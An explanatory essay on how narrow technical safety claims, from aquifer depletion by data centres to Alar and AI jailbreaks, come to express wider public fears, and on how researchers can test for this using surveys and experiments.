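# How Technical Safety Claims Come to Stand for Wider Public Fears

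## What it means for a safety claim to stand for a wider fear

Public disputes about new technology often focus on a narrow question of safety, while much of the feeling behind them concerns work, power or trust. Suppose a resident tells a planning board that a proposed data centre, which may need a lot of water to cool its computers, will drain the local aquifer. Afterwards she tells a neighbour that AI will take her children's jobs. A hydrologist can check the claim about the aquifer, but no survey of the site can settle whether AI will take her children's jobs, and the board has no power over that anyway.

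Her statement about the aquifer is a *technical risk claim*, a statement that a technology can cause a specific harm by a specific route, which experts can in principle check. Her remark in the car park expresses a *diffuse anxiety*, a broad unease about a technology that isn't tied to a single testable harm, such as fear of lost work, lost control or concentrated power. A technical risk claim becomes a *stand-in* when people use it to express a diffuse anxiety as well as, or instead of, concern about the harm it names.

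A safety claim can stand for a wider fear and still be true. Whether the aquifer runs low depends on how much water the data centre pumps and how fast rain refills the ground, not on the resident's feelings about her children's careers. A developer who points to her other worries has therefore not answered her about the water. Nor would a falling water table show that AI will take anyone's job. In an older case, a real danger was tied to a false accusation. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, recount that bad water was a persistent danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but became a political matter only when persecutors of the Jews accused them of poisoning the wells.

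Technical risk claims are narrow by design. The sociologist Szerszynski (2011) explains in *Emerging technologies and risk* that formal assessment defines risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of 100 deaths therefore counts the same as a 50% chance of two, because both come to one expected death. Global equity, the concentration of power and the way technologies shape what people want don't obviously fit this formula. Someone who cares about one of these issues but faces a body that considers only risk has a reason to look for a physical harm to raise instead.

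### What a speaker may mean

Some people who make a safety claim have no wider fear behind it. The political scientist Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, gave the example of people in a slum neighbourhood who want a traffic light and know whether they are getting what they need. Similarly, a resident with a shallow well who objects to a data centre's water use may have no further objection once the centre gets its water elsewhere.

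Some people who make a safety claim are expressing only a diffuse anxiety. Edelman suspected something similar in the American debate over antiballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles. Supporters spoke of protection against foreign enemies, but he thought their support might rest on fear of unemployment in the aerospace industry. This was conjecture, and it would be hard to confirm by asking supporters, because Edelman allowed that the motive might be subconscious.

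Many speakers probably mean both the safety claim and the wider fear. Observers commonly attribute European hostility to genetically modified food to worries about health. *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (2020) cites a Norwegian survey and focus groups in which this hostility also reflected distrust of the multinational agrochemical companies that control the technology. The paper leaves open whether the companies deserve that distrust.

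The line between claim and anxiety is one that analysts draw. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?* (2017) compared ten years of British public discussions of new technologies with what experts and policymakers wrote about them. The expert and policy material contained separate clusters of talk about matters such as risks, while the public discussed hopes and dangers together, technology by technology, and judged each technology by how someone was using it and where it was taking society. The resident might find it odd to be asked whether she meant the water or the jobs. Sorting real speakers into the three cases therefore takes tests, not hunches about their motives.

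### Where the idea comes from

In *Symbolism*, the linguist Sapir (1934) distinguished two kinds of symbol. Referential symbols are efficient ways to refer to things, and the ticking of a telegraph is a nearly pure example. Condensation symbols release emotional tension in a compressed form, as in the washing ritual of an obsessive patient. Sapir thought that ordinary behaviour generally blends the two, and gave the example of writing, whose spelling would be easier to reform if it served only to refer.

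Edelman applied the distinction to politics. In his account, the facts about a policy must be uncertain and the matter must worry large numbers of people before condensation dominates. The policy then evokes strong feelings about issues that may be quite different from the one under debate. A symbol can be mainly referential for one person and mainly expressive for another, or serve both functions for the same person. The three cases above come from these possibilities.

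*Language and Social Problems* (Edelman, 1974) argues that people hold their views about a problem's cause, the authorities in charge and the right remedy as a set, so a reference to any one of them evokes the rest. The reference works best when it is implicit. A speaker who says outright that laziness causes poverty invites counterevidence, but one who mentions "the welfare problem" in passing does not. By the same reasoning, a remark about an aquifer can evoke a whole picture of distant companies that benefit while the town bears the harm, without anyone having to defend that picture.

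Nobody can attend to every danger, so people have to choose which ones to worry about. In *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argue that this choice depends on how people organise themselves. Their examples include a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern.

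In their account of American environmentalism, a voluntary group is always at risk of falling apart because it cannot order its members to stay. It often adopts strict equality because it has no established authority to fall back on. A large outside danger holds the group together, and a greater danger binds it more strongly, so such groups come to dwell on small probabilities of catastrophe, especially nuclear accidents. Arguments about nature then also become arguments about whether big government and big industry deserve their power.

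Douglas later described something very close to a stand-in in *Risk and Blame* (1992), citing Edward Burger's essay "Health as a Surrogate for the Environment". Burger argued that Americans who want to protect the environment have to present their proposals as protecting the health of individuals, because only that rallies support. Douglas attributed this to an individualist culture, in which people use the language of risk to defend the individual against everyone else.

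The German sociologist Ulrich Beck saw the change as historical. His *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986 and in English in 1992, describes industrial societies as having added a politics of safety, with the motto "I am afraid", to a politics of scarcity, with the motto "I am hungry". On Tansey and O'Riordan's reading, Beck's argument drew its force from combining three points: the new risks are everywhere, people feel powerless against them, and people depend for protection on the science that produced them. If that is right, fear of physical harm is hard to separate from fear of lost control, since the people who fear the harm must rely on those who made it. Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* adds that once a group represents a risk, its other features disappear. Similarly, a technology's owners and purposes can drop out of view once everyone agrees to discuss its dangers.

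In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Brian Wynne (2006), a British scholar of science and its publics, argued that scientific institutions treated the whole dispute over genetically modified crops as a question of safety. In research that used open-ended questions, people also talked about effects that nobody had predicted, whether they could trust the institutions that would have to deal with those effects, and the interests and purposes driving the technology. They did not typically demand a halt, but they wanted officials to admit the limits of prediction, plan for surprises and let others debate what the technology was for.

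In Wynne's clearest example, experts defined the risk of nuclear power as human deaths from radiation in a plant's routine discharges. That definition left out illness short of death, long-term waste, uranium mining, weapons, civil liberties and the number of plants that might follow. The experts could therefore be entirely right about routine discharges without answering the questions most of their opponents were asking.

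### Who has made the mistake?

Officials and many scientists have long attributed public opposition to misunderstanding. In the nuclear disputes of the 1970s, they contrasted the "objective" risk known to experts with the "perceived" risk exaggerated by the public. In the 1990s, they could also point to Eurobarometer surveys in which more than 30% of people appeared to believe that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. Critics call this explanation the deficit model. Wynne accepts that the ignorance exists, even among scientists outside their own fields, but denies that it explains the opposition. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (2008), Wynne later argued that the error comes from calling such a dispute a "risk issue". This label assumes that people care only about risk, so anyone who uses it must attribute their dissent to ignorance or rejection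 of the science.

Critics have accused Wynne of romanticising what ordinary people know. He replies that the dispute is about which questions matter, and hardly about how much expertise lay people have. Two of those critics, Collins and Evans, would leave questions of knowledge to experts and questions of meaning to democratic institutions. On their view, experts could address one of the resident's two worries and democratic institutions the other. Wynne doubts that the two kinds of question are ever so separate, because institutions present choices about purposes as if they were scientific findings.

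Edelman's view is closer to the officials' view than Wynne's is, though he was critical of officials. He thought people who respond to a condensation symbol take their beliefs from social cues. He wrote that those beliefs may be reasonable but often are not.

Douglas and Wildavsky also reject the charge of ignorance, arguing that every group, including the powerful ones, selects its dangers. Their account is weaker on the dangers themselves, and a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books objected that some pollution is real. The Hima of Uganda believe that a person who eats vegetables and then drinks milk endangers the cattle. This does not generally make cows sick, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. The reviewer added that Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from a liquefied gas plant that, by a 1978 British government estimate, had a 0.1% chance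 each year of an accident killing more than 1,500 people, and suggested that fear of such a plant hardly needs a sociological explanation. Douglas answered such critics in *Risk and Blame* that the dangers are horribly real and that her argument concerns how people politicise them. She added that facts about risk are necessary when the parties share a goal, but that no quantity of them will reconcile anyone to a decision they fundamentally disapprove of.

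Her answer is sound within its limits, but it does not support the stronger versions of the idea. The New York Times Book Review took *Risk and Culture* to suggest that complaints about hazards should never be taken at face value. Wynne holds that public concerns about risk are *always* also concerns about dependence on institutions. Taken literally, either statement rules out a resident who is worried only about her well. The measurements do not support claims this strong. Douglas cites work by Wildavsky and Karl Dake that found political bias to be the strongest predictor of attitudes to risk. But Tansey and O'Riordan report a survey by Marris and colleagues in which the highest correlation between cultural outlook and ratings of risk was 0.34, and only 14% of respondents fitted one of the theory's cultural types unambiguously. Defenders reply that the theory describes social settings,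 so a questionnaire about individuals is a poor test of it. They may be right, but the strong version still has little evidence behind it. Researchers have to establish case by case whether a safety claim stands for a wider fear.

### The parts of the process

Three technical claims about AI risk recur in public argument alongside claims about data centres. Some researchers and commentators state a *p(doom)*, their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. They do not agree on how to define the catastrophe, so two people who give the same figure may mean different events.

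A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts in which the model's safeguards fail.

A *deepfake* is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. People can use a deepfake to defraud or defame someone, but much of the worry is that people won't be able to trust any recording.

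A technical safety claim comes to stand for a wider fear, and to have effects in that role, through several changes. It first has to spread, through processes that researchers call social amplification and availability cascades. Often it also has to suit a *forum*, a body such as a regulator, court or planning board that decides a dispute and has rules about which arguments count.

| Part | What happens | Where it shows |
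|---|---|---|
| Spread | Media, institutions and groups repeat a claim to people who never saw the evidence for it | All the cases |
| Narrowing | Experts and officials take up one part of a broad dispute, and the rest falls away | Recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources), where debate came down to containment: measures that keep a hazardous organism from escaping or surviving outside the laboratory |
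| Replacement | One technical risk claim takes over from another | Nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), from self-replicating machines to toxic particles |
| Compression | People fold several fears into one number | Extinction probabilities |
| Reading a test as a verdict | Readers treat a result about certain inputs as a ruling on whether anyone controls the technology | Jailbreaks |
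| Widening | Concern about particular harms grows into a general loss of trust | Deepfakes |
| Fitting to a forum | Objectors lead with the argument that the forum can act on | Data centres |
| Effect on research | Attention, money and staff follow the prominent claim, perhaps at the expense of other problems (*crowding out*) | AI safety research |

A safety claim can come to stand for a wider fear without anyone lying. Edelman observed that the people who spread the most powerful political symbols believe in them. People can also fit a claim to its audience without written rules. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, British authorities blamed its fallout for contamination on the Cumbrian fells, where many sheep farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. One farmer Wynne interviewed, whose brother worked at Sellafield, was openly torn over what to believe. Farmers from further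 away told Wynne that they held the plant partly responsible but avoided saying so around people who depended on it.

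## How a technical claim spreads beyond the experts

Few people can check a technical risk claim themselves. They hear it from a newspaper, an official or a friend, any of whom may have dropped a qualification or added emphasis. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues at Clark University in Massachusetts and the institute Decision Research in Oregon tried to describe this whole process in a single framework. They wanted to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and heavy economic losses.

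One of their main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation, and increased public opposition to nuclear power. They suggested it may even have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

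### Signals, stations and ripples

The framework begins with a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. Signals about the event reach people through "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the media, activist groups, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station lets some signals through, interprets them, attaches values to them and sends out a new message. The word "amplification" comes from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal.

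A message about a factory's emissions might contain a measurement, an inference that the emissions threaten health, a judgement that they exceed the permitted level, and a symbolic image such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing such symbols may be the most powerful single way to change a message. When one is added, people can start to use a claim about a pollutant to express fear of the company that emits it.

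The filtering can start with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that people also breathed it in from leaded petrol, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was intensely worried about those. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

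Heavy coverage of a technical claim can raise public concern, whether or not the coverage is accurate. Public disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic claims can also spread fear. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania. Claims also tend to lose detail as they spread. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which ten people passed on information about a risk one after another, and the messages became shorter and less accurate.

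People's responses then have further effects, which the 1988 article compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In one of its examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. These effects can also include new regulations, higher insurance costs and lost trust in institutions, and they can even change the physical risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

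### What a small accident seems to reveal

A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant-DNA laboratory can cause widespread alarm if people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the system. Kasperson and colleagues use the term *signal value* for what people infer from an event about future dangers.

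"The Social Amplification of Risk: A Conceptual Framework" (1988) lists five events that may have high signal value, with the message people might take from each. A scientific dispute over a health study may suggest that the experts don't understand the hazard. An official's resignation on grounds of conscience may suggest that managers are hiding something. When regulators reassure residents that a contaminant in their water is a very low risk compared with others, residents may conclude that the regulators don't care about the people it will harm. Four of the five messages are about the competence or honesty of the people in charge, while the fifth, about damage to the ozone layer, is purely about a physical danger.

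Signal value is therefore the part of the framework closest to the idea of a stand-in, but alarm at a small accident may be reasonable. The first leak from a new kind of laboratory may be good evidence that the safety estimates were wrong, whereas one more train crash adds little to what people already know about trains. Trust affects how people interpret that evidence, and Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, describes distrust of institutions and their managers as important to amplification.

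### How belief spreads and doubt goes quiet

The framework lists the stages of the process but gives less explanation of why a belief keeps gaining strength. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argue that this shortcut can produce an *availability cascade*, in which talking about a danger makes it easier to recall and more plausible to others, leading more people to talk about it.

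Cascades are partly informational, because people treat what others believe as evidence. Suppose Ames says that an old waste dump is dangerous. Barr has reservations but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed the idea, but takes it seriously once two people believe it, and Douglas accepts it because three do. By the time Entin hears about the dump, four friends agree, and he reasons that they can't all be wrong. But together they have little more evidence than Ames had at the start. Each of them behaved sensibly given how little they knew, but the belief may still be false. Because it rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new information may be enough to overturn it.

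The other part is reputational. People who doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem stupid or callous. The Cumbrian sheep farmers also kept quiet, but they were hiding suspicion of Sellafield rather than doubts about the danger.

Hidden doubts also distort the information that everyone else receives. If Cotton privately thinks the dump is safe but says otherwise, Douglas hears three people sounding alarmed when only two are, and he may become sincerely alarmed himself. As sceptics fall silent, the remaining ones find it harder to trust their own judgement, and eventually nobody may even think of the doubts that people once kept to themselves.

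Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and say they work in government, business, the media and charities. Environmental groups, for example, publicise chemical spills, and companies that want limits on damages publicise absurdly large jury awards. Kuran and Sunstein think many of these campaigners, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say. The campaigns can also do good, in their view, by drawing attention to a neglected problem, so a cascade is not evidence that the claim behind it is false.

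### One person in a hundred

Cascades depend on people differing in how readily they join in. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will, and showed that the outcome can depend heavily on the exact pattern of thresholds in a group. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to rumours, since some people need to hear a story from several others before they will repeat it.

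Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, their threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 people are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there.

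The same rule produces both results. If *N* people have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of *N* or lower will have joined by the next step. The process stops when a step adds no one new. In the first crowd, two people have thresholds of 1 or lower, so the number of rioters grows from one to two. In the second crowd, only one person does, so the riot stops at one person.

Granovetter imagined two almost identical crowds, and newspapers that wrongly described one as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Likewise, the presence or absence of public alarm about a technology does not show how inclined most people were to worry. Kuran and Sunstein make a similar point about countries, noting that nuclear power is widely accepted in France but arouses considerable fear in the United States. That comparison is only suggestive, because the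 two countries differ in many other ways.

The example also exaggerates how finely balanced a crowd is likely to be, because it assumes that people act exactly when others reach their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people occasionally join early, hold back or drop out by chance. In one version, they departed from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. Such small amounts of randomness largely removed the unpredictability, because a chance early joiner could keep the spread going where it would otherwise have stopped. Granovetter's article therefore shows that similar publics *can* react very differently, but not how often they do. He also did not try to explain where people's thresholds came from.

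### The Alar scare

Kuran and Sunstein's account of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer, shows how a cascade can work. About 1% of Alar was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year safety study. Moderate amounts of Alar had not increased tumours in rats and mice, but high doses of UDMH had. From these early results, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer.

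The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim about Alar in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones over it. The actress Meryl Streep founded a group to campaign against pesticides. The NRDC had planned for people to hear the message from many outlets in a short time, until the story spread without its help. The EPA reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed and many schools had stopped serving them. One person telephoned to ask if apple juice belonged in a toxic waste dump rather than the sink. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the year ended.

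Kuran and Sunstein regard this as a costly mistake. They note that the EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure, and that a United Nations panel found Alar no danger to people. Others disagree, including David Rall and Philip Landrigan, who wrote in The Washington Post in 1998 that the Alar episode was "based on solid science". Kuran and Sunstein mention this view only in a footnote. The growers sued over the broadcast and lost because the judge decided they could not prove its statements false. That ruling did not establish that the statements were true. Kuran and Sunstein took most of their narrative from a book by Aaron Wildavsky, whose earlier work with Mary Douglas had traced environmental alarm to the needs of activist groups.

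Kuran and Sunstein's evidence is strongest on the size of the risk. The NRDC's estimate was about 26 times the EPA's first one, and parents had no easy way to tell which was better. But Kuran and Sunstein call a risk of one in 250,000 "nontrivial", so a claim that Alar posed *some* danger could have been right even if the number given was far too high. Their evidence of reputational pressure is thinner. They argue plausibly that no politician wants to seem careless about children's health, but in their account of the episode they name no official who privately doubted the danger and kept quiet.

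The speed of the scare also does not show that it stood for wider fears. An NRDC lawyer did turn the claim into a complaint about the regulator, asking what kind of risk the EPA would need to see before it acted. But parents who threw away apple juice may have been afraid only of the juice. Some may have shown *probability neglect*, in which people react to how frightening an outcome is and largely ignore how likely it is.

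### Whose estimate is the baseline?

A researcher needs something to compare a reaction with before calling it amplified. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the 1988 framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and the public's response as a distortion of it. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to rule this out, writing that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. But they set out to explain strong reactions to risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so they still used the expert estimate to choose which cases needed explaining.

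Social influences also shape expert estimates, as the EPA's handling of ethylene dibromide showed. Urquhart, Potter and colleagues (2017), in *Expert risk perceptions and the social amplification of risk*, found the same in a study of tree pests and diseases in Britain, where experts considered what they believed worried the public when forming their own judgements. To address this, Jerry Busby, Dominic Duckett and others have proposed studying how each group explains and responds to the others' views of a risk, without treating any group's view as the correct one. This approach is fairer to the public, but researchers who adopt it can no longer claim that a particular reaction was too strong.

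It is also unclear whether the framework describes coverage that is out of proportion to a risk or a change in the risk itself, a question raised in James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic*. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) chose to study coverage and measured it against other news. They collected 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and identified 14 events that stood out from the usual coverage of their subject. They also found that COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. Their method needs no expert estimate of risk, but it cannot show whether a risk that received unusual attention deserved it.

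Another objection is that a signal does not simply travel from experts to an audience. In a study for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Petts, Horlick-Jones and Murdock examined British newspaper and television reports from the first half of 1999 and how members of the public interpreted risks. In *Social amplification of risk* (2001), they reported that people combined what they saw in the media with personal experience and local knowledge, and that journalists tried to reflect their audiences' concerns as well as shape them. They concluded that the social amplification framework was useful for raising questions but could not fully explain the effects of many different media, or of the symbols those media use. The 1988 article mentions symbols and personal networks but says little about how they work.

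Defenders of the framework have answered some of these criticisms. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues describe it as a way of organising evidence, not a theory, and report the argument that it therefore need not make predictions. They also stress that societies play risks down. The original article gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples, and the review adds the American opioid crisis, in which the public response stayed muted before 2011 even as the warning signs grew. These cases are good evidence against the view that the framework exists to dismiss public fears, but they don't solve the baseline problem, because researchers who say that the public underrates radon still rely on an expert estimate.

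### Why one claim and not another?

Kuran and Sunstein recognise that a cascade needs a receptive public. They argue that in late twentieth-century America, an alarm about nuclear power was far more likely to spread than one about sugar, because everyone could see how inconvenient giving up sugar would be. They also list features that make a risk harder to accept: it is new, people cannot control it, it threatens children, or people distrust the institutions responsible for it. Such lists narrow down the risks that might cause alarm but don't identify which one will. *The social amplification of risk*, a paper on the framework's theoretical foundations, criticises psychological studies for identifying these features without explaining why people attend to some and ignore others.

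*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on media attention to genetically modified food. People saw more risk in the food as coverage increased, and this effect appeared to fade as coverage declined. They also came to see less benefit in it, but that change lasted for at least a year after the first reports. A wider judgement of the technology may have outlasted the alarm that prompted it, though the result doesn't show what that judgement was about.

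A claim may also become prominent first and attract wider concerns afterwards. The 2022 review cites research in which social media users attached their own interests to a risk debate that was already under way. If this is common, a claim may come to represent a wider fear partly because of when it became prominent.

*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, a 2026 study, lists false answers, bias, leaks of private data and misinformation among the dangers that current coverage of generative AI emphasises. A cascade could spread claims about any of these, but neither the amplification framework nor the cascade model can predict which one people will use to talk about their jobs.

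## How to test whether a claim is a stand-in

Once a claim has become prominent, researchers can look for evidence that people are using it to express a wider fear. Suppose many people in a town say that a proposed data centre will drain the aquifer. If water is their only concern, they should worry less when the centre needs less water, and drop their opposition when it needs none. They should talk about water when an interviewer asks an open question, and act as if they expect a shortage. These expectations, and one about trust, lead to five tests.

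| Test | What it measures | Result that points to a stand-in | What else could produce that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the stated size of the hazard | Whether concern depends on size | Concern stays the same | Fear of the outcome whatever its odds; disbelief in the figure; too few people in the survey |
| 2. Fix the hazard, or show that it is small | Whether opposition depends on the hazard | Opposition stays, or moves to a new claim | Other sincere objections; doubt that the fix will work |
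| 3. Ask for reasons in people's own words | What people raise without prompting | They talk mainly about jobs, power or trust | Recent news; what they feel able to tell an interviewer |
| 4. Compare distrust of institutions with knowledge of the hazard | Which one goes with belief in the claim | Distrust predicts belief better | Good reasons for distrust; a poor measure of knowledge |
| 5. Look at priorities and behaviour | Whether people live as if the claim were true | They rank the issue low and change nothing | Powerlessness; cost; a harm that seems far off |

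### Changing the size of the hazard

For the first test, a researcher splits people at random into two groups, tells one that the data centre will use a little water and the other that it will use a lot, and compares how many in each group oppose it. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a clear difference in opposition must come from what they were told about water use. A result that shows no difference is harder to interpret.

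Suppose each group has *n* people and a share *p* of them would normally oppose the centre. By chance, the share in any one group varies around *p* with a variance of p(1−p)/n. The variances of the two groups add up, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(2p(1−p)/n). Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only about 5% of the time, so the smallest clear difference is about

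1.96 × √(2p(1−p)/n)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 750, the part under the root is 0.48/750, or 0.00064. Its square root is about 0.025, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.05, or five percentage points. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports an experiment with roughly these numbers. Clark and Halsey varied the comparisons that accompanied a data centre's water and electricity figures and found little change in opposition.

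"No effect" in a survey of that size therefore means, at best, no effect larger than about five points. The survey would miss a real effect of exactly five points about half the time. A real effect would have to be about seven points for the survey to detect it four times out of five. Halving the smallest clear difference takes four times as many people.

People may also disbelieve the figure. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump, the health department publicised controlled studies that showed little evidence of harm. One mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of numbers, began to cry and took the numbers as the explanation for their illness. A researcher can check for this problem by asking people afterwards how large they think the hazard is. If the new figure hasn't changed their estimates, the experiment hasn't tested whether the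 size of the hazard matters to them.

### Fear that ignores the odds

The main difficulty with the first test is that someone can believe the figure, fear exactly the harm it describes, and still not respond to the figure. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) traced such probability neglect to strong emotion.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that shows the pattern. People imagined that they faced either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. For the penalty, the median amount was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, respectively.

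Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read about a risk of one in 1,000,000 and others about one in 100,000. When the question mentioned cancer without describing it, students at Harvard offered an average of $59 to remove the smaller risk and $241 to remove the larger one, about four times as much for ten times the risk. When the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $212 and $250, which did not differ clearly.

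In another experiment, Harvard students named the price at which they would accept a real shock. For a shock that day, the median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. Nothing suggests that the students were objecting to anything other than the shock itself, so sincere fear of a hazard can fail the first test.

The experiments are better evidence that people respond too little to probability than that they don't respond at all. The groups had between 12 and 23 students each. With 14 people per group and half of them opposed to something, the formula above gives a smallest clear difference of 37 points. The formula is for shares and doesn't apply directly to prices, but groups this small can miss large effects. In the shock experiment, the *mean* price for a shock that was certain to happen that day was $1,283, almost twice the $661 for a 1% chance, although a few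 very high answers raised both figures. The arsenic result is more reliable, because the description of the cancer had a statistically significant effect on how strongly students responded to the odds.

Anger can also make people less sensitive to the size of a risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite research by Peter Sandman and colleagues on nuclear waste and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. A tenfold difference in risk affected people's judgements about radon but not about nuclear waste, which someone else had imposed on them. The reaction to nuclear waste is closer to a stand-in, since the anger may be directed at whoever produced the waste. A researcher could tell anger from dread by keeping the risk the same and varying who is responsible for it. Someone who fears only cancer should be equally worried whoever is responsible.

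Sunstein wrote that large differences in probability often matter to people, though less than standard theory predicts, and that people pay more attention to the odds when they can see what they would give up for a precaution. He cited an unpublished study in which frequent flyers were willing to give up less money and time than other travellers to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. The first test might therefore give a better answer if a survey about data centres also described what the town would lose by stopping the project. Sunstein also allowed that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, which may be true of a new technology.

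### Taking the hazard away

The second test is to ask people about a hypothetical project without the hazard. *What's in It for Me?*, from the American think tank Third Way, cites the think tank's own poll on data centres that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to customers. 41% of people still opposed building them in their state, while 43% were in favour. The opponents may have had concerns other than water and bills, but those could have been about noise or air pollution. They may also have doubted that any company would meet those conditions.

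Opposition sometimes falls when the stated problem goes away. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about automating a range of occupations. People supported automation in 30% of occupations given what AI could do at the time, and in 58% when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. For many jobs, then, AI's performance seems to have been the real objection. Resistance to AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. Friis and Riley concluded that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, which looks a little strong when 42% of occupations still lacked support. The same people rated each job under both conditions, so they could see what the researchers had changed and may have adjusted their answers to suit.

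A simpler version of the test is to ask people to predict their own reaction. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, reports a survey in which 64% of Americans opposed genetic modification, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reports that the share of opponents who took this position was higher in Germany (87.4%) and France (93.1%). On the face of it, these people were not arguing about safety.

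Other psychologists disagreed. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalysed the American data and found that, among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* defends the simpler explanation that people oppose the food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. The critics reasonably object to the question itself, because someone convinced the food is dangerous may find it hard to imagine a version with only minor risks, and answer about the food she believes is in the shops.

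The same doubt applies to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which found that most people did not oppose the uses of AI it asked about, but most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. A fixed moral objection is also not necessarily a stand-in. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who agrees is stating the objection openly and doesn't need a safety claim to express it. The paper adds that testing whether opposition depends on outcomes would require questions that vary those outcomes, such as the expected harm to civilians.

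A stronger design is to answer a different objection for each group of people and compare the results. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported that opposition to engineered food responded specifically to answers to the moral objection. In the data centre town, a researcher could tell some residents that the centre will recycle its water and others that it will guarantee local jobs. If only the second message reduced opposition, that would be good evidence that the objection about water was partly about jobs.

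A resident who raises a new claim after the first has been dealt with may not be hiding anything, because they may have had several objections all along and led with the best one. Researchers should therefore record everyone's full list of reasons before offering a fix, and count only objections first raised afterwards as evidence that the original claim was a stand-in.

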